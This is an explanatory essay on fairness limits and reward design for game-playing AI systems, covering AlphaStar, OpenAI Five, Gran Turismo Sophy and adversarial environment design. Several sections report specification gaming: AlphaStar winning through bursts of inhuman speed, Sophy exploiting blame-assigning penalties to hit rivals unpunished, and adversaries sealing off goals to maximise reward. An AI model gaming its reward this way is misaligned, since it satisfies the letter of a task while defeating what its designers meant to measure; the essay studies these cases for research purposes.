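StarCraft players manage an economy ("macro") while controlling individual units in their army ("micro"). Good micro can make up for a smaller army. For example, a player can pull each damaged unit back before it dies so it can fight again. A person can do this for a few units at once, but a program without limits could do it for every unit on the map. If that is enough to win, training will reinforce it and do little to teach the program strategy.

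Players measure speed in *actions per minute* (APM). According to *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, people typically make 30 to 300 actions per minute, and professionals often spike above 500. Some older StarCraft programs execute tens of thousands. In the main AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note that such speeds make certain strategies unworkable.

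APM includes commands that change nothing, such as clicking three times where once would do. Professionals make many of these, partly to keep their hands warm for the next battle. *Effective actions per minute* (EPM) leaves them out. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) describes a moment in one game when the human player's APM was 461 and EPM was 48, while AlphaStar's APM and EPM were both 221.

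Programs also have an advantage in *reaction delay*, the time between an event in the game and the agent's first possible response. The game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step could respond almost immediately and would take more than 1,300 actions a minute.

Time limits change what a game tests even when its rules stay the same. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's lead developers, uses chess as an example. Without a clock, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of one microsecond per game makes it mostly a test of how efficiently the chess program is written.

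DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, had designed their research interface to resemble a human player's. Agents saw the game through a screen and selected units by pointing at them, partly so that they would not need superhuman speed to command each unit separately. AlphaStar instead used a "raw" interface, which gave it a list of units and let it command any of them by its place in the list. Liu argues that this made the problem much easier than the one DeepMind had set out to solve.

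### The January 2019 matches

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained for 14 days in a league of agents that played one another. In December 2018 it beat the professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. Both sides played Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally plays another race, Zerg. Each player faced a different agent in every game, so neither could learn an opponent's habits.

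In these ten games AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, as though the camera were zoomed all the way out. Areas that none of its units could see stayed hidden. A human player sees one screen of the map in detail at a time and has to keep moving the camera.

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, both professional players. AlphaStar averaged 350 milliseconds between observing and acting. It shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, similar to the professionals.

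After the December matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera and could act only within its view. In DeepMind's internal ratings, this version was almost as strong as one trained with the raw interface, but MaNa beat it in a live game on 24 January. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that MaNa exploited the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. Korzekwa mainly blames the added difficulty of the camera and the short training, half as long as that of the agents MaNa had lost to. But the earlier agents may have had the same weakness, and one game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

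DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better macro and micro decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or the raw interface. The evidence was thin, because the camera experiment tested only the interface and DeepMind reported no comparison with a stricter limit on speed. The internal ratings came from games between agents, and those games had not exposed the weakness that MaNa found.

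### What the averages hid

Players objected that AlphaStar's low average number of actions per minute concealed short bursts of extremely fast and precise control. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft fan site, compared some of its moves to those of programs with inhuman speed. One example was its use of Blink, which lets a unit called the Stalker teleport a short distance, for example to get out of enemy range when it is about to die.

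Korzekwa examined the recorded games in five-second intervals. The second game against MaNa shows why the totals are misleading:

| | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM over the game | 180 | 270 |
| Highest five-second APM | 495 | 615 |
| What the player was doing at the peak | Fighting | Switching rapidly between groups of workers and a building |

MaNa's fastest burst of actions came early in the game and probably had little effect on it, whereas AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game. During that burst, AlphaStar was choosing targets, moving units out of danger and disabling enemies.

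Korzekwa found that combat peaks in 15 recorded games between professionals were usually about 200 to 350 APM. Some were higher, but they seemed to include redundant clicks or orders to train new units. One professional won without a measured combat peak above 215. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that it was fast enough for its speed to have substantially influenced the match.

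This analysis is imperfect because Korzekwa judged by eye whether players were fighting, and the software sometimes recorded events a few seconds off, which matters with five-second intervals. Still, the gap is large, and DeepMind partly conceded the point five days after the announcement. It added a note saying that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both men.

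Aleksi Pietikäinen reported even higher speeds, above 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, in an article discussed on the forum LessWrong (*Did AlphaStar just click faster*). His figures may differ from Korzekwa's because of how actions were counted, since StarCraft's own counter can record one AlphaStar command as up to three actions.

In excerpts published by Boing Boing, Pietikäinen also suggests that DeepMind had to relax the speed limit because AlphaStar had picked up redundant clicking from human games and could not unlearn it. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this habit would have given AlphaStar no advantage, since the clicks were redundant, and that it would not explain any extra clicks that were useful. The theory counts against AlphaStar only if it later used the spare allowance for useful actions, and nobody has shown that it did.

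### How a burst passes a one-minute limit

The January agents did have action caps. DeepMind limited them to average rates of 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. A cap of this kind says that for every starting time $t$,

$$N(t,\, t + w) \le c$$

where $N$ is the number of actions in that interval, $w$ is the length of the window and $c$ is the most actions it may contain. A rate of 600 APM over five seconds means at most 50 actions.

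Suppose the agent makes 45 actions in a five-second battle, then two a second for the rest of the minute. Its total is $45 + 55 \times 2 = 155$, a modest figure for a professional, but during the battle it acts at 540 APM. The table compares this invented minute with the January caps and with DeepMind's later cap of 22 actions in any five seconds. The figures for longer windows in the last column follow from that later cap.

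| Window | Most actions in the example | January cap | Later cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 45 | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 65 | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 95 | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 155 | 300 | 264 |

The burst satisfies every January cap. It breaks the later cap when actions are counted over five seconds, but not over 15 seconds or more, so a limit of 264 actions a minute with no shorter window would have allowed it.

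A five-second window has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent could make all 22 actions in about one second, one per game step, and then wait. Its rate during that second would be about 1,300 APM, and a battle can change a great deal in that time.

### The revised rules

For the later tests, DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard employees about the camera, the action cap and the delays. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers.

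The new AlphaStar had to choose where to point a camera. Outside the view, the interface hid some information about enemy units and prevented certain actions, such as placing a building. Liu gives the view as 32 by 20 game units, about 16% of a small 64-by-64 map.

A monitoring program sat between AlphaStar and the game and enforced the cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target together count as one agent action, though the game's counter may record three. Moving the camera also counts as one action, although the game's counter ignores it. AlphaStar therefore had to divide its actions between moving the camera and giving orders, as human players do.

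AlphaStar's reactions were slow for two reasons. In live games, about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action in the game. AlphaStar also set the time of its next observation in advance, with an average wait of 370 milliseconds. If every wait were exactly that long, an event at a random moment would occur 185 milliseconds before the next observation on average, and the total delay would average about 295. The true average must be longer, because the waits varied, with some lasting several seconds, and an event is more likely to fall within a long one.

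TLO helped set these limits and approved them. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but "not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". His opinion is well informed but not independent, since he was on the project team and co-wrote the paper. His standard is also lenient, because a person might in theory be able to perform any one of AlphaStar's manoeuvres but not keep performing them for a whole game.

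### Results on the public ladder

The revised AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under anonymous accounts. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which games were against AlphaStar. Korzekwa observed that this anonymity gave DeepMind another reason to choose realistic limits, because inhuman speed would have revealed the program.

AlphaStar had a separate agent for each of the three races. Each agent played 30 games in the final evaluation and reached Grandmaster, the top league. The rating is Blizzard's version of Elo. The last two columns give the EPM that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

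| Race | Rating | Games won | Average EPM, AlphaStar | Average EPM, humans | Near-peak EPM, AlphaStar | Near-peak EPM, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, but not above the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334, and their formula implies an expected win rate of only about 46% against him for even the Protoss agent. AlphaStar had won their first match 5–0, but comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the new limits, because TLO played an unfamiliar race in that match and AlphaStar now had to handle several maps.

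On average, AlphaStar now took slightly more effective actions per minute (EPM) than people did, but its peaks were lower. Vinyals and colleagues cite the lower peaks as a sign that the limits were fair. But human peaks don't necessarily show what people can do in a fight. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166 EPM, or 69 actions a second, which nobody can produce by pressing separate keys. Zerg players can give the same order to many units by holding down one key, which probably explains much of that figure. Peak figures could therefore be misleading here, as average figures were in January, when they made AlphaStar look slow.

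### Tests of the limits

DeepMind also trained agents under different action caps. In these tests, agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, with a simpler training scheme. Each agent's Elo rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents.

| Action cap, compared with the standard one | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No actions allowed | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
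| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

AlphaStar scored 148 points lower without the cap, even though it could have left the extra actions unused. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining micro instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the cap made the contest fair to people and also made AlphaStar a better player within the same amount of training.

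This result is the most direct evidence that unrestricted speed can draw training away from strategy. But that explanation is a guess that the ratings alone can't confirm, and the uncapped agent might have caught up with much longer training.

Halving the cap lowered performance against other agents by only four points. DeepMind could apparently have set the cap at 11 actions in five seconds, which few people would have called superhuman, and lost little strength. The loss might have been larger against human opponents. The result still supports Liu's proposal that an AI should be mechanically weaker than its human opponents, so that its wins have to come from cleverer tactics.

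The camera restriction more clearly weakened the agents. Agents that had only imitated human games beat StarCraft's strongest standard built-in opponent 96% of the time without the restriction and 87% with it. DeepMind did not report the same comparison for agents trained in the full league.

### What the limits leave out

AlphaStar never misclicks, because it picks units from a list, whereas a person may select the wrong unit when two overlap on the screen. It can also select its own units outside the camera view, which is why Liu calls the camera restriction a "fake camera". People can do something similar by assigning groups of units to keys, though less flexibly.

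Vinyals and colleagues reply that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, because its training penalized it for straying too far from human behaviour. They add that it targets locations more precisely than people do outside the camera view, but less precisely inside it.

Liu's examples suggest that perfect selection did matter. In one game, a group of Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers, reached AlphaStar's workers. A person would sensibly have retreated. AlphaStar fought back with the workers and lost none of them, pulling out each injured one and returning it to the fight within seconds, even though the units were almost on top of one another. This would have been reckless with less reliable control, so AlphaStar's precision affected its strategy as well as its execution.

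The cap also charges the same for every action, however hard it would be for a person. Fitts's law, a standard model of pointing, says that the time $T$ needed to hit a target of width $W$ at distance $D$ is roughly

$$T = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the device. A small, distant target takes longer, and AlphaStar pays nothing for the difference. Designers could add a delay based on this formula. Liu suggests a simpler remedy, which is to make a fixed share of the agent's actions go wrong, starting at 5%.

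AlphaStar also does not tire, so its control is as steady in the last minute of a game as in the first. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Garry Kasparov raised the need for rest as a difference between himself and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. Fatigue probably matters less in a ten-minute StarCraft game than in a long chess match.

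It is still hard to say how much of AlphaStar's success on the ladder came from strategy. Liu attributes many of its wins to small advantages in unit control that accumulated over a game, and notes that unusual tactics could still defeat it. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later analysis of the recorded games, describes the reasons for its success as still unclear.

### Why a fairness rule is not a bug fix

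StarCraft II processed AlphaStar's commands correctly, however fast they came. But the task, "win at StarCraft," left out the assumption that the player has human hands. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of a task's specification, and the interface belongs there for the same reason. An agent that wins through speed meets the specification as written but does not show what its designers wanted to find out.

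A bug fix corrects the environment for everyone, whereas a fairness rule restricts one player so that a particular comparison makes sense. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same game with machines on both sides. Hiders who push a ramp through a solid wall are still exploiting a fault when their opponents are other agents, but two equally fast StarCraft programs have no unfair advantage over each other, even if they play a strange version of the game.

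Whether a fairness rule is needed therefore depends on what the researchers want to claim. Canaan and colleagues cite a writer named Huang, who saw AlphaStar's unit control as a strength because the research is meant to help solve real problems and a system should use whatever advantages it has. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to win, but it doesn't support DeepMind's claim in January that AlphaStar won by making better decisions than people.

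Fairness rules also have no correct setting. Nothing about StarCraft makes a cap of 22 actions right and a cap of 25 wrong, whereas a ramp either can or can't pass through a wall. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between people and AI in a game can be completely fair. Designers can still choose a limit strict enough that speed is unlikely to explain a win, and they can publish results at several settings.

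Some fairness rules give the agent extra abilities. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), later DeepMind research on the same game, keeps a limit on the agent's action rate because acting at every game step would be unfair to people. But people can repeat some commands very quickly by hitting the same key, so the interface also lets the agent repeat certain actions up to four times in one step.

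## OpenAI Five and later systems: reaction delays and restricted games

While DeepMind worked on AlphaStar, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, or *hero*, instead of an army. Clicking speed matters less than in StarCraft, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) treats reaction time as the key measure of a player's dexterity. OpenAI slowed the system's reactions to make them more human. It also left parts of the game out of the system's matches, mostly for reasons unrelated to fairness.

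### Game data instead of a screen

OpenAI Five played from a list of numbers rather than from images of the screen. The list came from an interface that Valve, the game's maker, provides for writing bots, and it described what was visible to the system's team, such as positions, health and items. In the final version, it held about 16,000 numbers at each step. OpenAI did this because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing needed.

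OpenAI Five's observations left out some things that human players can see. According to OpenAI (2018), an early version omitted the zones where one hero's shrapnel rains down. The agents learned to leave a zone when their health began to fall, but not to avoid entering one.

The larger difference favoured OpenAI Five. A person has to click around to check items or look at another part of the map, while OpenAI Five received all this information at once. Berner and colleagues also record removing some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, but do not explain what these revealed. In matches before that date, the system may have had information that its opponents lacked.

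Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of one neural network. Each copy chose an action every fourth frame, so no hero could take more than 450 actions a minute. In June 2018, the heroes averaged 150 to 170.

Hand-written scripts also chose which abilities to improve, which items to buy and which to keep ready for use, and they controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. Until December 2018 a script also decided when to pay to revive a dead hero. OpenAI transferred such decisions to the policy gradually. When it tried to hand over the revival decision all at once, the agents made poor choices at first, adapted their whole strategy to games full of these mistakes, and lost skill.

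A separate program drafted the heroes. It used the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible match-ups in the final pool of 17 heroes, then made the pick with the best worst-case outcome.

### From 80 to 217 milliseconds

In the first five-hero version, an event could occur up to three frames before the system's next observation, and the system could respond one frame after that. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave the average, as quoted in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018):

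$$\left(\frac{0+1+2+3}{4} + 1\right) \times 33 \text{ ms} = 82.5 \text{ ms}$$

In July 2018 OpenAI announced an increase in OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. The final system took between five and eight frames to react, or 217 milliseconds on average.

The extra delay is four frames, or one decision step. In the final system, the game kept running while the network computed its response to the last observation, and that response took effect one step later. This also made training more efficient, because neither the game nor the network had to wait for the other.

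People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues think reactions are probably slower in a Dota match, where a player has much more to watch, so OpenAI Five probably still reacted faster than its opponents. OpenAI saw no sign that the longer delay had changed how the system played, and credited the system's strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. It published no win rates for the two delay settings, so outsiders can't check this.

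### What each restriction was for

A restriction can make a contest fairer to people, make training feasible, or rule out behaviour that works but the designers dislike. The table gives the main purpose of each of OpenAI's restrictions.

| Restriction | When OpenAI lifted it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reaction delay | Kept | Fairness |
| No "cheating" observations | Kept | Fairness |
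| One action every fourth frame | Kept | Feasibility |
| Same five heroes on both teams | By August 2018, for a pool of 18, later 17 | Feasibility |
| No wards (items that reveal part of the map) | By August 2018 | Feasibility |
| No fighting Roshan, a powerful neutral monster | By August 2018 | Feasibility |
| No invisibility items | By August 2018 | Feasibility |
| No Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge or Infused Raindrop | Apparently by August 2018 | Feasibility |
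| Five invulnerable couriers per team | 18 August 2018 | Feasibility |
| No scouting or absorbing attacks with those couriers | With the couriers | Unwanted behaviour |
| No Bottle (an item) | October 2018 | Feasibility |
| No Divine Rapier (an item) | November 2018 | Feasibility |
| No Scan (an ability that detects enemies) | By April 2019 | Feasibility |
| No items or runes that give a player extra units to control | Never | Feasibility |

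Feasibility is the most common reason because, as OpenAI explained, most restrictions covered parts of the game that it had not yet built into the system. A few entries are debatable. For example, acting every fourth frame also brought the system's reactions closer to human speed.

An item can disrupt training even after engineers have added it, as Divine Rapier did. The Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. When Berner and colleagues retrained the system from scratch in the final version of the game, agents got worse once they began using the Rapier but kept improving when it was banned.

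Restrictions meant to make training feasible can also make a match less fair. Professionals had spent years playing a game with more than 100 heroes, and much of what they had learned was useless in the restricted game. OpenAI Five had practised the restricted game almost exclusively, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years by April 2019.

It is unclear how many heroes the system could have handled. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried up to 25 heroes in the main system, the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of human players (OpenAI, 2019). They were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final match, so OpenAI went back to 17. Early training speed was evidently a poor predictor of how much training it would take to reach professional level.

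The ban on using couriers to spy on the enemy or block attacks was necessary only because another restriction made couriers invulnerable. Normally each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill, so using it this way was risky. A script controlled OpenAI Five's couriers, so the ban mainly constrained the humans.

During training, OpenAI also assigned heroes to lanes and penalized them for leaving, because its agents tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes and give up the resources in the other two. A later test found that this had little benefit.

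Another adjustment closed a loophole in self-play itself. The agents earned points for collecting gold, so two teams controlled by the same policy could both have scored well by leaving each other alone. OpenAI therefore subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's:

$$r_i = \rho_i - \bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the hero's original reward. At 0.006 points per unit of gold, a peaceful game in which every hero collected 1,000 gold would have paid each of them 6 points. After the subtraction it pays nothing.

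### Matches against professionals and the public

| Date | Opponents | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience members | 4 | 0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
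| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | The public | 7,215 | 42 |

OpenAI Five lost only one game on 5 August, one in which the audience chose heroes. It lost two games on 22–23 August at The International, the annual world championship.

OG was somewhat weaker in April 2019 than its title suggests. Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking put the team eleventh, but expected OpenAI Five to beat higher-ranked teams too with enough training. Irpan had thought OG would have a chance only if the restrictions differed radically from those at The International, and they didn't. OpenAI attributed OpenAI Five's improvement since August to eight times as much training computation.

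OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins when it reported that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games. People had abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games counted as wins. Without those games, the system won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

### How people found weaknesses

OpenAI's earlier agent for one-against-one Dota beat other bots in March 2017, but human opponents confused it. OpenAI then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started beating people. Later, a test player found a way to beat it consistently, and OpenAI increased the randomization until the player began to lose.

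The five-hero system at first sought large group fights. According to Berner and colleagues, this led to quick wins when it gained an early lead, but opponents who avoided fights could get far ahead, and the system could not recover. The match lengths fit this account. From June to August 2018, the seven wins in the table averaged 22 minutes and the five losses averaged 44. Five of the wins ended in surrender, which exaggerates the gap, but it is still large.

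Later versions avoided fights when behind and gathered resources instead. In October, OpenAI Five won two games against Team Lithium, each lasting more than 48 minutes.

OpenAI opened the system to the public partly to find out whether people could reliably exploit it. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the team, told GamesBeat that they had been waiting for "a missed blind spot" to appear. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games, some more than once, but Berner and colleagues don't describe their tactics. It is therefore unclear whether these teams found a repeatable trick or simply played well.

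The high win rate is also only weak evidence that no such trick existed. The public had just four days to find one, and nobody trained an adversarial policy against the system. KataGo would presumably beat nearly every member of the public at Go, yet an adversarial policy trained against it won 97% of games.

### Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo

Unwanted behaviour was the main difficulty with Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from the research company Sony AI. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained it to race against people on a PlayStation, and described the work in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Its physical advantages were limited, because its car could not brake harder than a human player's and it acted only ten times a second. The team tried rates of up to 60 times a second and found no substantial benefit.

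An agent rewarded for making progress and passing other cars has an incentive to push them aside. Racing rules allow some contact, and human stewards judge from context who deserves a penalty. The game gave Sophy data on when cars had touched, but not on who was to blame.

*Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) describes how the team first penalized every collision. The agent became too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way to them. With very large penalties, it pulled off to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

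Next they tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. Every version of this rule had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without losing points. These were flaws in the reward, because the simulator handled the collisions correctly but the scoring assigned blame incorrectly. About a week before the first public race in July 2021, expert testers warned that the agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

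The final scheme combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clear misconduct. The total penalty for a collision can be written as

$$P = c_1 + c_2 v^2 B + c_3 U$$

where the weights $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive. $B$ is 1 if the agent hit another car from behind and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the difference in speed. $U$ is 1 for collisions that the agent probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The team used this last term only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks.

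The first term penalizes the agent even when another driver hits it. This is unfair by racing standards, but it closes the loopholes because the agent cannot avoid the penalty by making a collision look like the other driver's fault. Training had also made the agent better at driving close to other cars, so the small penalty no longer made it drive timidly.

The agent's behavior around other cars also depended on its training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. Copies of the agent were also poor training opponents, because a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has never encountered such early braking can run into the car ahead. The team therefore chose a mixture of opponents by hand.

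Sophy's team lost to four top human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July and won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the October race at Sarthe, Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The team's driving was acceptable by human standards but not notably cleaner than the humans' driving.

### The Grok 5 challenge

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in which Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would play League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. The model would have to watch the monitor through a camera, and it would react and click no faster than a human. In December, Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk’s Grok 5 AI* (2025) described a possible 2026 exhibition against the professional team T1. T1 player Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, expected his team to win. As of early December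 2026, there seem to be no reports that the match has taken place.

All three proposed limits are for fairness. The camera would remove the direct access to game data that OpenAI Five had, but it might not be much of a handicap. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes a newer racing agent that drives using only a camera view and its own car's motion sensors. It consistently finished first against 19 opponents, even when it started last. On one track it beat the original Sophy, partly because the camera shows which way other cars are facing, while Sophy's data represented each car as a point. However, the new agent was trained with the help of a critic that had full access to the game data.

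The limit on click rate would need a time window, since AlphaStar stayed within its one-minute limit while acting very fast in battles. The proposal also doesn't cover click accuracy.

### What equal conditions would mean

Equal conditions could mean the same equipment, the same physical and perceptual limits, or the same preparation. If the system used a camera and a mouse, both sides would have the same equipment, but a camera can capture a whole screen sharply, while a person sees fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A system that needs thousands of years of play cannot, in practice, have the same preparation as a person.

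An agent with a human-like average reaction delay can still react much faster than people do during a game. OpenAI Five's average delay was close to the laboratory figure for people, but it didn't depend on what was happening in the game. Any player who has to divide their attention will react more slowly to events they aren't watching for. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person reacts in 250 milliseconds to an event they are watching for and in 1.5 seconds to one elsewhere on the map. If half of the important events are elsewhere, the person's average is 875 milliseconds, about four times OpenAI Five's.

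Some differences favoured the humans. When OpenAI Five aimed an ability at the ground, it had to choose from a grid of 81 points around a unit, whereas a person can click anywhere. Slower reactions would not have offset this restriction, nor would they have removed the system's biggest advantage, which was coordination. Its five heroes ran on identical networks with almost identical information, and the final version let each network use part of what the others had computed, while human teammates have to talk to each other.

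## Adversaries that build unsolvable levels, and regret as the remedy

In the games described so far, people built the simulated world and the learners competed inside it. Researchers can also let a learner build part of the world, which saves them the slow work of writing varied training situations by hand. If they reward this builder whenever the agent training there fails, its surest way to earn the reward is to set an impossible task, which teaches the agent nothing.

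*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the term *unsupervised environment design* for the automatic generation of training tasks. It proposed rewarding the task-builder for the agent's *regret*, which is zero when the task is impossible.

### Three ways to choose a level

An environment's *free parameters* are the features its designer leaves open, such as the positions of the walls, the start and the goal in a maze game. One complete setting of these parameters, such as a particular maze, is a *level*. The parameters may also change during an episode. If they are forces that push a simulated robot at each time step, one level is the whole sequence of forces. A method of unsupervised environment design uses the agent's current policy to choose levels for its next round of training.

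Let $\theta$ stand for a level and $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on it. The simplest method, *domain randomization*, draws $\theta$ at random, regardless of the policy. OpenAI did something similar when it varied the heroes' health and speed in Dota 2.

However, random levels rarely have much structure. Blocks scattered over a grid seldom form rooms with doorways, so an agent can train on many of these mazes without learning to walk around a wall. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes an agent that trained this way and then could not find the goal in a level with just four rooms.

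A *minimax adversary* is a learner that looks for the level on which the current policy does worst:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, U_\theta(\pi)$$

Dennis and colleagues proposed an adversary that looks for the level with the highest regret instead:

$$\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \left[\max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

Regret here means the best score any policy could get on the level minus the score the agent actually gets.

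### How a minimax adversary walls off the goal

The main experiments of Dennis and colleagues used a maze game on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, and then has 50 turns in which to place wall blocks. A block placed on an occupied square has no effect, so the adversary can use fewer than 50. The agent sees only a patch of five by five squares. It scores nothing if it runs out of time, and if it reaches the goal it scores

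$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of steps it took and $T$ is the most it was allowed.

These rules don't require a route from the start to the goal. The agent cannot move diagonally, so four blocks around the goal seal it off, and two are enough if the goal is in a corner. The agent in training, which Dennis and colleagues call the *protagonist*, then scores 0 whatever it does. That is the lowest score in the game, so a minimax adversary that has learned to seal the goal cannot increase its reward by building anything else.

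The protagonist is also stuck, because every action in a sealed maze has the same result. The evader had the same problem when its pursuer could not hold a course. Jaques and Dennis write that the adversary "has succeeded in its task", but the agent gets no opportunity to learn.

A path-finding program can easily check each maze and reject those with no route. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that an exact check is often impractical in more complex environments. Even with a check, a minimax adversary restricted to solvable mazes could keep building long, winding ones, which a beginner may fail every time, scoring 0 just as in a sealed maze.

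Minimax training can work when designers limit what the adversary can do. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them, and reported policies that coped better with disturbances and with differences between training and test conditions.

However, the limit has to be right. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole while an adversary pushes the pole. If the adversary can choose forces that no controller could withstand, it will always choose them, and the controller will practise only impossible versions of the task. Designers can find a suitable limit by hand or, as the paper proposes, let the adversary choose impossible settings but penalize it heavily for doing so. Even a beatable adversary can learn faster than the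 protagonist, which, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable.

### A worked example with three mazes

To calculate regret exactly, one would need to know the best achievable score on every level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the *antagonist*, which plays the same levels as the protagonist. Suppose the adversary can choose between three mazes, on which the two agents have these invented average scores:

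| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Minimax adversary's reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

If the agents have 250 steps per maze, a score of 0.9 means reaching the goal in about 28 steps, and 0.8 means about 56. The protagonist would average 0.2 on the middling maze if it matched the antagonist's time in one attempt out of four and ran out of time in the other three.

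A minimax adversary picks the impossible maze because that maze gives it the highest reward. Random selection picks each maze a third of the time, so the protagonist spends two-thirds of its training on mazes where it learns little or nothing. An adversary rewarded for regret picks the middling maze. The antagonist's score of 0.8 shows that this maze can be solved, and the protagonist's score of 0.2 shows that the protagonist still has something to learn from it.

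Regret also helps to order levels from easy to hard, because the agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. Jaques and Dennis explain this with a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails at everything. On a maze that takes at least 25 steps, the antagonist scores 0.91, so the regret is 0.91. On one that takes 75 steps, the regret is only 0.73. The adversary therefore gets the most reward by building the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. When the protagonist learns to solve that maze as quickly as the antagonist does, the regret falls to zero, and a slightly harder maze brings more reward. The result is an autocurriculum in which the adversary's levels replace an opponent's strategies.

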